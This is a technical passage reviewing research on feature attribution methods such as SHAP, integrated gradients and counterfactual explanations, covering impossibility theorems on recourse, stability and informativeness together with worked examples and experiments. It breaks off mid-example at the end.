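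Agreement between methods is no guarantee either, as Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. This gave them 32,768 features from the middle of the model. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and scored each feature's contribution to a probe's output. They then increased single features inside GPT-2 and measured how far its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word shifted.

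When the probe was a small neural network, the sizes of the SHAP and IG scores each had a rank correlation of about 0.28 with the sizes of the measured effects across 116 features. The signed scores did not predict the direction of the effects, with correlations of −0.16 for SHAP and −0.05 for IG, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The attribution methods' scores correlated much more strongly with each other, between 0.42 and 0.80.

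The linear probe is more revealing, because each of its SHAP and IG scores is a weight times a distance from the baseline average. These scores did not predict the direction of the effects either (correlation −0.05), but the weights alone did (0.41). Xie and Al-Moubayed had averaged the scores over many sentences. A feature's distances above and below its average nearly cancel over such a sample, so the sign of the averaged score depends mostly on which sentences were sampled. A linear model on tabular data has the same problem.

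Scores for individual sentences did a little better. For features that were active in a sentence, the scores had an average correlation of 0.14 with the direction of the effect of switching the feature off, and 0.09 when the probe was a neural network. In all these comparisons, the scores explain the probe, while the measured effects are changes in GPT-2's own output. GPT-2 may not rely on the features that the probe uses, so some of the mismatch could come from the probe.

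Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in ways that should change their sentiment, and checked whether the scores identified the features whose activity changed. The area under the ROC curve was 0.792 when they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, but 0.520, close to chance, when they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence. The likely reason is that most of these features are inactive most of the time, so their baseline averages are close to zero. A feature that the deletion switches off then gets a score near zero, just like the thousands of features that were never involved.

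## Can an attribution be stable and still give correct advice?

People also want explanations to be stable. Two customers with nearly the same finances should get nearly the same advice, and a bank that retrains its model on the same data should not have to give its customers new reasons. The gradient and some other methods escape the main impossibility theorem, which leaves open whether a method can give correct advice and also be stable. Several proofs show that stability conflicts with other things people want from the scores, although each proof defines stability differently.

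### Opposite advice for nearly identical photos

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat an attribution as advice about which way to move. Their running example is a website that checks profile pictures. A program compares the average brightness of the person with that of the background, and accepts the picture if the two differ enough, whichever is lighter. (The idea came from van Erven's attempts to get a Dutch railway card, when he could not work out what was wrong with his picture.)

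Let $x$ be the person's brightness minus the background's, in units such that the program accepts every picture with $|x| \ge 1$. Suppose better lighting lets an applicant change $x$ by at most 1.5. An applicant at $-0.9$ can get accepted by lowering $x$ to $-1$, but not by raising it to $1$, which would take a change of 1.9. An applicant at $0.9$ can get accepted only by raising $x$. If a positive score means "raise $x$" and a negative one means "lower it", the score must be negative at $-0.9$ and positive at $0.9$.

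A score that changes continuously from one of those points to the other must be zero somewhere between them, and a zero gives the applicant no direction. Yet every rejected applicant can be accepted by changing $x$. Lowering $x$ works for anyone at $0.5$ or below, and raising it works for anyone at $-0.5$ or above, so applicants from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ can do either.

The conflict arises only when applicants can move at least 1 but less than 2. If they can move less than 1, those near the middle can't get accepted, so a zero score there does no harm. If they can move 2 or more, raising $x$ works for everyone, so a constant positive score is both stable and correct. Fokkema and colleagues find the same limits for a two-feature model that accepts the points outside a circle of radius 1.

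### The general theorem

The formal definition is deliberately generous. Let $u(x,y)$ be what a user at $x$ gains if she moves to $y$, and let $\tau$ be the gain that would satisfy her. The set $T(x)$ contains every satisfactory point $y$ that lies within a distance $\delta$ of $x$ and that she is able to reach (she can't lower her age, for example). An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever $T(x)$ is not empty,

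$$\phi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some } y \in T(x).$$

The scores therefore only have to point towards one satisfactory destination, and their size doesn't matter. If a user has no satisfactory destination, any scores are acceptable. A method is robust if $\phi$ is continuous in $x$, which is also a weak requirement because a continuous score can still change very steeply.

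Each property is easy to achieve alone. A constant score is robust. A counterfactual explanation, which finds the nearest input with the desired outcome and reports the difference from $x$, is always recourse sensitive. In the photo example, the recommended change is $-0.99$ for an applicant at $-0.01$ and $+0.99$ for one at $0.01$, so the explanation changes abruptly between them and is not robust.

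The theorem applies to every distance $\delta > 0$ and every gain that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move, provided there are two outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ such that going from $z_1$ to $z_2$ satisfies the user and staying at $z_1$ does not. For any such distance and gain, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

The proof builds a wider version of the photo rule. The model outputs $z_1$ at every point within $\tfrac34\delta$ of zero, changes linearly to $z_2$ at a distance of $\tfrac78\delta$, and stays there. A user between $-\tfrac34\delta$ and $\tfrac18\delta$ can reach $z_2$ by moving left, and a user between $-\tfrac18\delta$ and $\tfrac34\delta$ can reach it by moving right. From $\tfrac14\delta$ to $\tfrac34\delta$, moving left only reaches points where the output is still $z_1$, so the score must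 be positive. By symmetry, it must be negative from $-\tfrac34\delta$ to $-\tfrac14\delta$. A continuous score must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where the user can reach $z_2$ by moving but not by staying put. With more features, the model can use one of them this way and ignore the rest.

This result concerns a different weakness from the one Bilodeau and colleagues found. It holds even when the attribution method has full access to the model and can compute anything from it, so missing information does not cause the failure. The theorem also applies to counterfactual explanations, which the main impossibility theorem does not cover because they are not complete. But the failure it guarantees is much smaller. For the photo rule, the score $\phi(x) = x$ is continuous and gives correct advice to every applicant except the one at exactly zero.

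In practice, the problem is the scores close to zero. They have the right sign, but many people take a tiny score to mean that the feature doesn't matter. These people would tell a whole band of applicants that brightness is irrelevant when it is the only thing the program checks. A rule that zero means "raise $x$" would give the last applicant correct advice, but the advice would then jump at zero even though the score does not.

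Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse should take priority over stability when the two conflict. The photo example supports this, because the counterfactual advice jumps at a point where both directions work. Two applicants with almost identical pictures get opposite advice, which may look unfair, but each can follow the advice and succeed. Fokkema and colleagues warn against dismissing such jumps as rare. A model with many separate regions of acceptance could put every user close to a jump.

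### Where the popular methods fail

For SmoothGrad, the counterexample is $f(x) = x^2$. The score is $2x$, which is zero at $x = 0$, even though moving in either direction from there increases the output.

The counterexample for integrated gradients (IG) is worse, because the advice is wrong on half the line. Let $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$, with the baseline at 0, and suppose a user wants to lower the output. The IG score is $e^{-x^2} - 1$, which is negative everywhere except at zero. If the user treats the sign as the direction to move, a negative score means "move left". At $x = 2$, moving left to $1$ raises the output from 0.02 to 0.37. If the user instead takes a negative score to mean that raising the feature lowers the output, the advice is right at $2$ but wrong at $-2$.

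For LIME and SHAP, Fokkema and colleagues give examples rather than a proof. They made 53 greyscale versions of one profile icon and used a rule that accepts a picture when the average pixel values of person and background differ by about 77. For one rejected picture, the gradient and LIME with its automatic division of the image both gave useful directions. For another, each method scored all pixels equally, with zero from the gradient methods and automatic LIME, a large positive number from LIME with hand-drawn regions, and a very small negative one from SHAP. None of these scores helps, because changing all pixels equally leaves the contrast unchanged. Darkening the background would have worked.

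The gradient of this rule is zero only when the two averages are equal, so the second picture sits at the centre of the rejected range, where the proof predicts trouble. (The paper treats IG as identical to the gradient here and leaves out the multiplication by the distance from the black baseline. Putting it back changes the sizes of the scores but not the zeros, so the flat result stands.)

### When both are possible

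For linear models, an attribution can be stable and still give correct advice. If a bank approves everyone who earns at least 42,000, the score "42,000 minus your income" is continuous and points the right way for every rejected customer. More generally, Fokkema and colleagues prove that the difference between $x$ and the nearest accepted input has both properties if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each rejected input then has a single nearest accepted input, which moves continuously as $x$ moves. The photo rule accepts two separate ranges, so its accepted set is not convex, and neural networks will rarely have a convex accepted set either.

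For models with one feature, they also give an exact test. Each user who has an option goes into a "left" or "right" group, according to a direction that works for her. (Users who are already satisfied can form a third group, with a score of zero.) A continuous and correct score exists exactly when the users can be grouped so that no two groups touch. With a reach of 1.5, the rejected photo applicants fill an unbroken interval whose ends need different directions, so the groups must touch. With a reach of 0.8, the applicants between $-0.2$ and $0.2$ have no options and separate the groups. A similar test works for models with many features if each user can change only one feature at a time.

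The remaining remedies change what the explanation contains. One remedy is to report every option instead of a single one. In the photo example, an applicant at $-0.6$ would see only "lower $x$" and an applicant at $-0.4$ would see both directions. The list still changes suddenly at $-0.5$, where the second option comes within reach, but applicants with nearly the same $x$ never get opposite advice. Whether this counts as continuous depends on the definition of continuity for sets, and Fokkema and colleagues leave that choice open.

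Another remedy is to describe the model using more abstract features. The photo rule is linear in $x^2$, the squared contrast. The score $1 - x^2$ for that feature is continuous and positive for every rejected applicant, and the advice is "increase the contrast". This may well be the most helpful explanation, if someone has found the right abstract feature and the applicant knows how to change it.

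### Scores that stay constant while the output changes

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region it computes a linear function, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_p x_p + b$. A small change in a feature has the same effect everywhere in a region, so it seems natural to require that the scores be the same too. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call this weak dependence: within a region the scores may depend on the weights and on $b$, but not on where in the region the input lies. The gradient has this property, since it equals the list of weights.

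A complete method cannot keep its scores constant throughout a region unless all the weights are zero. Constant scores would have a constant sum, but in a complete method the sum changes with the model's output, which changes as the input moves.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove a more general result, because their version of completeness requires only that some formula can recover $f(x)$ from the scores and the input. A linear function of $p$ features is defined by $p + 1$ numbers, its $p$ weights and a constant, but there are only $p$ scores. At least two different linear functions must therefore have the same scores, and no formula can return the right output for both throughout the region. (This follows only if the scores vary continuously with the weights and the constant, an assumption missing from the proof.) Their result allows for exceptions, such as ReLU networks with no constants.

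The following model shows what goes wrong with IG:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2\max(0, x_1 - 1) + 3x_2 - 2\max(0, x_2 - 1).$$

It equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are below 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. Srinivas and Fleuret use a function with the same two pieces that drops to zero elsewhere. The version here is continuous, so a small ReLU network can compute it, and it gives the same scores at the inputs they chose. With the baseline at $(0,0)$, the IG scores are:

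| Input | Output | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.5,\ 1.5)$ | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| $(2,\ 2)$ | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| $(4,\ 4)$ | 16 | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs lie in the same region, where a small increase in $x_1$ changes the output three times as much as an equal increase in $x_2$. But the scores rank $x_2$ higher at the first input, the two equally at the second, and $x_1$ higher at the third. SHAP gives the same scores because this model is a sum of one-feature functions. The ranking changes because the scores also include the features' effects below 1, where $x_2$ had more influence.

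So complete scores can't depend on the local linear function alone. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a stronger result in Theorem 3.4, that if the method is also linear, the local function doesn't restrict the score at all.

Srinivas and Fleuret respond by adding more numbers. If a ReLU network has no constants, doubling the input doubles the output, and it follows that $f(x)$ is exactly the sum of each slope times its feature. Ordinary networks do have constants, called biases, inside their units. One can treat each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, and the same argument then gives

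$$f(x) = \sum_{j} x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} + \sum_{k} b_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k},$$

where $b_k$ are the biases. The full-gradient representation consists of the slopes $\partial f/\partial x_j$ and the bias terms $b_k\,\partial f/\partial b_k$. In the model above, whenever both features exceed 1, the slopes are 3 and 1 and the two bias terms are $-2$ and $+2$. These four numbers are the same throughout the region, and together with the input they give the exact output.

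The first part of this list is the gradient, which has the same strengths and weaknesses as before for someone who wants to know the effect of a small change. The bias terms only account for the rest of the output, and there is one for every bias in the network, which is far too many to show to anybody.

For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret combine all the terms into a single picture called FullGrad. It again has one score per pixel, so it can't have both properties, as they acknowledge. FullGrad did well in their tests. When they blacked out the lowest-scoring pixels in ImageNet photographs, the network's output changed less with FullGrad than with IG, SmoothGrad or the plain gradient. When they removed the highest-scoring pixels from a set of small photographs and trained a new network on what was left, FullGrad lowered the accuracy most. But their way of combining the terms worked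 badly on a task that involved turning a handwritten 8 into a 3, where the signs of the scores matter, and they advise choosing the combination to suit the application.

### Rankings that survive retraining

In a May 2026 preprint, Caraker and colleagues study whether feature rankings are stable under retraining. They rank features by their importance to the model as a whole, for example by average absolute SHAP value over many inputs. They want a ranking to be faithful, meaning it agrees with the model's own scores, and stable, meaning it is the same for every retrained model. They also want it to be "complete", meaning it puts every pair of features in order. "Decisive" is a clearer word for this last property, which is unrelated to whether scores add up.

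The proof takes four lines. Suppose a lender's data contain income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated, and that one good model gives income the higher score while an equally good model gives the debt ratio the higher score. A decisive ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for the second model too, so it is not faithful to that model. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and decisive at once.

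The theorem is almost obvious, because one fixed list cannot match two models that rank the features differently. It matters if such pairs of models exist, and Caraker and colleagues argue that they must if the two features are interchangeable in the data. Swapping the two inputs of any good model that relies more on income gives a model that predicts equally well on average but relies more on debt. If the training procedure is not biased towards either feature and depends on a random seed, each order should come up half the time.

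They then predict how unequally a single model will score two correlated features. In gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, whichever feature the first tree uses takes most of the signal that the two share. Their formula for the ratio of the two scores is $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. For $\rho = 0.9$ it gives 5.26, but when they trained such models and counted how often the trees used each feature, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. They also checked 305 theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. That is good evidence that the results follow from their assumptions, but it can't show that trained models satisfy those assumptions.

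In practice, two correlated features are seldom exactly interchangeable, so the size of the problem has to be measured. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They consider this a lower bound because they estimate the survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at their 10% threshold.

The preprint's experiments with artificial data are less consistent. They varied the difference between the true effects of two features and recorded the flip rate, which is how often two retrained models ranked the pair in opposite orders. For a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, one table gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero. The preprint therefore doesn't establish how close two features' effects must be before retraining is as likely to reverse their order as to keep it.

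### What does an average over 25 models explain?

The preprint's remedy is to train at least 25 models with different random seeds, average the importance scores, and report a tie when the difference between two features is too small to trust. This gives up decisiveness, but the averages vary less, since the variance of an average over $M$ independently trained models is $1/M$ times that of a single model's score.

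Caraker and colleagues summarise the benefit as a flip rate below 1%, but their own results are more mixed. In their comparison on artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced the rate from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. (Interchangeable features would have started at 50%, so the data must have favoured one feature in most pairs.) For the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. Their formula for the number of models needed to bring the flip rate down to 5% is

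$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference between the two scores and $\sigma$ is how much that difference varies between models. For this pair $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, which gives roughly 120 models. The preprint nevertheless reports a flip rate of zero with 50. That may be an artefact, because the pool of trained models seems to have numbered 50, and drawing all of them gives the same average every time.

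Averaging is useful to a researcher who wants to know which features matter for predicting an outcome, regardless of which model is trained. It is less useful to a customer, because the bank makes its decision with only one of the 25 models. The preprint distinguishes between explaining one model and explaining what a class of models tends to learn, and it recommends averaging for the latter. It also recommends showing the single model's SHAP values, with a warning, to anyone who needs to examine a deployed system.

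But it then proposes averaging for the notices in which American lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit. In an experiment with a correlation of 0.9, 28% of the stated reasons changed from one retrained model to another, and Caraker and colleagues suggest that the notice should name income and debt jointly. This would be stable, but if the deployed model relies almost entirely on debt, a customer who acts on the notice by earning more while her debt ratio stays the same will barely change the model's output.

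## Does a simpler model make an attribution informative?

Linear models avoid almost all the difficulties described so far. A user can recover their weights from SHAP scores, and a score that changes continuously can still give every customer correct advice. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (later retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*), Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) conjecture more generally that a model with a useful explanation for every input must be simple. To prove a version of the conjecture, they needed a definition of "useful" that doesn't depend on what the user wants to know.

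### What an explanation rules out

Suppose a user knows that the model belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$ and sees its prediction at the input $x$. The models still possible are those in $\mathcal{F}$ with the same output at $x$, which form the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The user then receives the explanation, which narrows this set to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the models that share both the prediction and the explanation.

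An explanation is trivial if the two sets are the same. This is true of an explanation that only repeats the prediction, even though it is perfectly accurate. It is also true of one that depends on the customer's data but not on the model, such as the name of her largest feature.

Ruling out a few models is not enough either. A decision tree's gradient is zero at almost every input, so learning that it is zero at $x$ rules out only trees whose output jumps exactly there. Günther and colleagues therefore require the remaining set to be less complex, and they measure this by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a set of functions can match random labels. Draw $n$ inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from the data distribution and toss a coin to give each a label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. For each function in the set, average the label times the output, and take the highest average that any function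 achieves. The complexity is the expected value of this best match:

$$R_n(\mathcal{G}) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(z_i).$$

If outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, a set of functions that can match any labels has complexity 1. A set with one function has complexity 0, because random labels agree with a fixed function as often as they disagree. An explanation is informative if

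$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}).$$

For example, let the model be $f(t) = wt$ with an unknown weight $w$ between $-1$ and $1$, let the data be uniform between $-1$ and $1$, and let $n = 1$. The prediction at $t = 0$ is 0 for every $w$, so it doesn't help the user determine $w$. The best match for an input $z$ is $|z|$, with $w$ at $1$ or $-1$ depending on the label, so the complexity is the average of $|z|$, which is $\tfrac12$. Once the user learns $w$, only one model remains and the complexity is 0.

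### Gradients need a limit on curvature

For the class of all differentiable models with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, the gradient is uninformative at every input in the interior of the data space, whatever the model and whatever $n$. The proof is short. Let $f$ be the actual model and $g$ any other model with the same output at $x$. Draw the sample first. With probability one, none of the sampled inputs is exactly $x$, so some small ball around $x$ contains none of them. Now build

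$$\tilde g = \psi f + (1 - \psi)\, g,$$

where $\psi$ is a smooth weight that equals 1 close to $x$ and 0 outside the ball. Close to $x$ the new model is the same as $f$, so it has the same prediction and gradient. At every sampled input it is the same as $g$, so it matches the random labels equally well. For any model that the gradient rules out, there is thus another with the correct gradient that does just as well on the sample.

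The argument works because the ball can be as small as the sample requires. Bilodeau and colleagues' claim about the gradient had a similar problem, because no single radius works for every differentiable model.

Limiting the slope alone doesn't make gradients informative, because a function can still turn around within an arbitrarily short distance. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if there is also a limit $\beta$ on how fast the slope changes. If the output rises in some direction from $x$, this limit means it must keep rising for a certain distance. There is some chance that every sampled input lies in that stretch and gets the label $-1$. Models with the right gradient match those labels badly. The mirror image $2f(x) - f$ matches them better, because it has the same prediction at $x$ but decreases in that direction.

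How much does the user learn? In the example with one feature, let the model now be any function with output 0 at $t = 0$, slopes between $-1$ and $1$, and a slope that changes by at most $\beta$ per unit. Before she learns the slope at 0, the complexity is 0.5. If the slope turns out to be 1, a direct calculation gives the complexity that remains:

| Limit $\beta$ on change of slope | Complexity after learning the slope |
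|---|---|
| 0 (straight lines) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.407 |
| 100 | 0.490 |
| none | 0.5 |

The definition counts the gradient as informative in the first four rows, although a fall from 0.5 to 0.49 is of little use. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework shows only whether an explanation is informative, not how informative it is, and that they don't know which values of $\beta$ would make an explanation useful in practice. They note that researchers have trained accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so limiting curvature needn't make a model inaccurate.

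### SHAP and decision trees

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP, unlike the gradient, draws on the model's behaviour far from $x$. The common version of SHAP depends only on the model's overall average and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x$. If the data have a density, a random sample almost surely contains no such input. A deep tree can therefore follow $f$ nearly everywhere and put a tiny leaf with the required label around each sampled input. The leaves can shift the average slightly, but a small change elsewhere restores it. (This needs an average strictly between $-1$ and $1$, which excludes only models with the same extreme output almost everywhere.) The new tree has the same prediction and scores at $x$ as $f$ but can match any labels on the sample, so the complexity is 1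 before and after the scores are known.

The result also holds for additive models whose one-feature functions are deep trees. SHAP recovers the contributions of such a model exactly, but knowing one value of each function doesn't constrain its values at other inputs.

For trees of depth at most $K$, SHAP is informative if the sample is large enough. Such a tree has at most $2^K$ leaves. If a tree needs all of them to match the sample's labels, it has none left for adjusting its average output, which can then take only a limited range of values. Completeness requires this average to equal the prediction minus the sum of the scores, so for some labels no tree with the given scores can match the sample.

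That proof uses only the sum of the scores. The model's average output, reported without any attribution, would be informative for the same reason. So the proof doesn't show that the division of credit between features is informative, and that division is the reason for using SHAP.

Günther and colleagues find the same pattern for two other kinds of explanation, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor consists of a rule, such as "income above 38,000 and no missed payments", and the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as $x$. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different decision from $x$.

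| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable models | Models with limits on slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth, all continuous models | Trees of limited depth |

Instead of simplifying the model, a developer can provide more information with the explanation. An anchor without exceptions fixes the decision over a whole region, so it is informative for trees of any depth if its rule covers a positive share of the data. A counterfactual is informative for every class in the table if it comes with a guarantee that no closer input changes the decision, but practical software searches locally and gives no such guarantee. A gradient is informative if the developer certifies that the slope changes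 by at most a stated amount per unit within a stated radius of the input, even if the user knows only a limit on the slope elsewhere.

### Informative is not the same as useful

Bilodeau and colleagues start from a specific question about the model and ask whether any way of interpreting the scores answers it with a better guarantee than random guessing. Günther and colleagues ask whether the explanation restricts the model's outputs on typical data, without choosing a question in advance. They regard this as an advantage, because a negative result then applies to every kind of information a user might look for. They call informativeness a "necessary, but not sufficient, requirement for explanations".

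A simpler model is certainly not sufficient. For example, two decision trees might use only income. The first outputs 0 below the 60th percentile of customers' incomes, 0.5 from there to the 80th percentile, and $-0.5$ above that. The second has the signs reversed. Both trees average 0, and both output 0 for a customer with the median income, so both give her income a SHAP score of 0. The trees have depth two, so SHAP is informative here by the theorem. But a rise to the 70th percentile would change the first tree's output to 0.5 and the second's to $-0.5$, and her SHAP scores don't reflect this difference.

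It is more doubtful that an explanation needs to be informative. Suppose the bank tells a rejected customer that its model would approve her at an income of 43,000 with everything else unchanged. That answers her question completely. Yet by the theorem on counterfactuals, the answer is uninformative for large classes of models, because it reveals the decision at only one more input, which a random sample will almost surely miss. The definition measures what she learns about the model's decisions for everyone, but she asked only about her own.

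Günther and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, that a local explanation should only account for one decision. They reply that one can't formally judge the quality of an explanation algorithm by looking at each explanation in isolation. That seems right for an auditor who collects explanations to learn how a model works, but it is less convincing for a customer who will receive only one.

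Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that SHAP, gradients, anchors or counterfactuals in their current form could be appropriate under the Act. They call such explanations "meaningless" unless the developer asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input. This is computer scientists' opinion about what legislators intended, and their theorems don't show what the law requires, which they say is still debated. If the right is meant to let auditors check a model, the results are a serious problem for these methods. If it is meant to let someone contest or change a decision about her, a correct counterfactual could be enough, but SHAP scores still wouldn't tell her which way to change her inputs.

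### Two features that only work together

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients. This class includes the simple function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, yet no pair of attribution scores can predict the effect of removing the function's features.

Take the input $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1, and let removing a feature mean setting it to zero. Removing $x_1$, $x_2$ or both lowers the output by 1. If the scores are $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, the predicted drops are $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2$, and the total error satisfies

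$$|1-\phi_1| + |1-\phi_2| + |1-\phi_1-\phi_2| \;\ge\; \big|(1-\phi_1) + (1-\phi_2) - (1-\phi_1-\phi_2)\big| = 1.$$

With the baseline at $(0,0)$, SHAP and integrated gradients (IG) both give $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. These scores correctly predict the effect of removing both features, but are off by $\tfrac12$ for removing each one alone. Scores of $(1,1)$ are correct for each single removal but off by 1 for the joint removal. The total error is 1 in both cases, and no pair of scores has a smaller total. A single score of 1 for the pair, counted as lost when either feature is removed, has no error.

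You, Qu and colleagues (2025) study this problem for larger products in *Sum-of-Parts*. They call the difference between the predicted and the actual drop the deletion error, and calculate its smallest possible total over all subsets for products of 2 to 20 features. The totals closely fit an exponential curve, and the researchers conjecture that this growth continues beyond 20 features.

For an even number $p$ of features, one can calculate the minimum exactly. The total error is a convex function of the scores and treats all features alike, so equal scores are at least as good as any others. The best equal score is $2/p$, and the total error is then

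$$\binom{p}{p/2} - 1.$$

This total is 1 for two features, 251 for ten and 184,755 for twenty, so the conjecture is right for even $p$. But the total is misleading, because the number of possible removals grows even faster. The average error is about 0.25 over the 1,023 possible removals for ten features, and about 0.18 for twenty features. A typical removal takes out about half the features, and scores of $2/p$ predict its effect well. They predict the effect of small removals poorly. With ten features, removing any one of them lowers the output by 1, but the best score predicts a drop of 0.2. SHAP predicts a drop of 0.1, because completeness makes the ten scores add up to 1.

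The effect of inserting features into an all-zero input is much easier to predict. For a single product, scores of zero are right for every insertion except the one that adds all the features, so the total error is 1 regardless of the number of features. To get an insertion error that grows with the number of features, You and colleagues use a sum of two products that share a third of the features. Here too, the total error grows but the typical error stays small. With 18 features, scores of zero give a total error of 128 over 262,144 subsets.

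You et al. conclude that models with one score per feature cannot handle high-dimensional data whose features are correlated. The word "correlated" is misleading, because their proofs make no assumption about how the features vary together in the data. The problem arises from interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Kang et al. found the same thing with the words "never fails", and both groups responded by scoring combinations of features.

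### One score per group

As a remedy, You and colleagues score groups of features. They prove that if the terms of a polynomial involve $m$ different groups of features, at most $m$ group scores are enough to predict the effect of every insertion and deletion without error. For $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, the groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ each have a score of 1. Removing $x_2$ affects both groups and lowers the output by 2, while removing $x_1$ affects only the first and lowers it by 1.

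However, $m$ can be very large. If each feature is either present or absent, any function is a polynomial with up to $2^p - 1$ terms. So the theorem guarantees a perfect explanation for any model, but the explanation may be as long as a list of the model's outputs. Groups are a practical remedy only if the model has few interactions, and someone has to find those interactions.

Their system, also called Sum-of-Parts, learns the groups. It adds two components to an existing network, the backbone, and leaves the backbone's weights unchanged. The first component picks up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the image patches or pieces of text. The backbone makes a prediction from each group with everything else masked. The second component gives the groups weights, many of them zero. The system computes its final output as the weighted sum of the group predictions, so the sum matches the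 output exactly.

However, Sum-of-Parts replaces the original network with a less accurate model rather than explaining it. On ImageNet-S, a set of photographs, the original network's error rate was 9.7% and that of Sum-of-Parts was 26.7%, which was still the lowest of the 15 explainable models compared. The closest competitor, at 30.6%, gave the original network only the fifth of each image with the highest SHAP scores. On MultiRC, a set of questions about short texts, the error rate rose only from 31.8% to 36.6%. In ablations on the photographs, 5 groups did about as well as 20.

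The groups helped detect reliance on a picture's background, a kind of spurious feature. When Sum-of-Parts classified a photograph correctly, 64.9% of the content of its groups belonged to the object, against 57.3% when it was wrong. These are averages, and the difference is modest. Two things limit what a group score can show about a single picture. The system chooses its groups and weights anew for each input, so removing a patch may also change the other groups' contributions. And the backbone is still as opaque within a group, so no score gives the effect of a small change to one patch.

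### Relevant features with a score of zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, judge the scores by logic instead of by removal errors. For a given input, call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the same output, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any of its features breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. (For models with numerical outputs, "the same" means within a tolerance that the user picks.)

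One of their examples has two yes/no features and a parameter that sets the size of the outputs. With the parameter at 1, it is a classifier with three classes, numbered $-5$, 1 and 3:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $-5$ |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input $(1,1)$ the class is 1. Fixing $x_1 = 1$ guarantees class 1 whatever $x_2$ is, but fixing only $x_2 = 1$ does not, because the class becomes 3 if $x_1$ changes to 0. So $\{x_1\}$ is the only minimal sufficient set, which makes $x_1$ relevant and $x_2$ irrelevant.

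To compute the SHAP scores, assume that all four inputs are equally likely. The average output is 0 with neither feature fixed, 1 with $x_1$ fixed, 2 with $x_2$ fixed and 1 with both fixed. The scores are therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 2) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(2 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 1.$$

SHAP gives all the credit to the irrelevant feature. It gives none to $x_1$ because the two effects of $x_1$ cancel, as the kidney test's did in the invented clinical trial. The scores also mislead a user who asks which feature would change the class if changed alone, since the answer is $x_1$.

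The failure doesn't depend on the example's artificial use of class numbers as quantities, which critics objected to in the group's earlier papers. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute score is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that yes/no functions with this property exist for any number of features from four upwards. Létoffé and colleagues extend the result to regression models, including some with a finite Lipschitz constant and some that are differentiable any number of times.

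A smooth model with the same fault is easy to write down. For features between 0 and 1, let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 + 0.1\,(1 - x_1)(8x_2 - 6).$$

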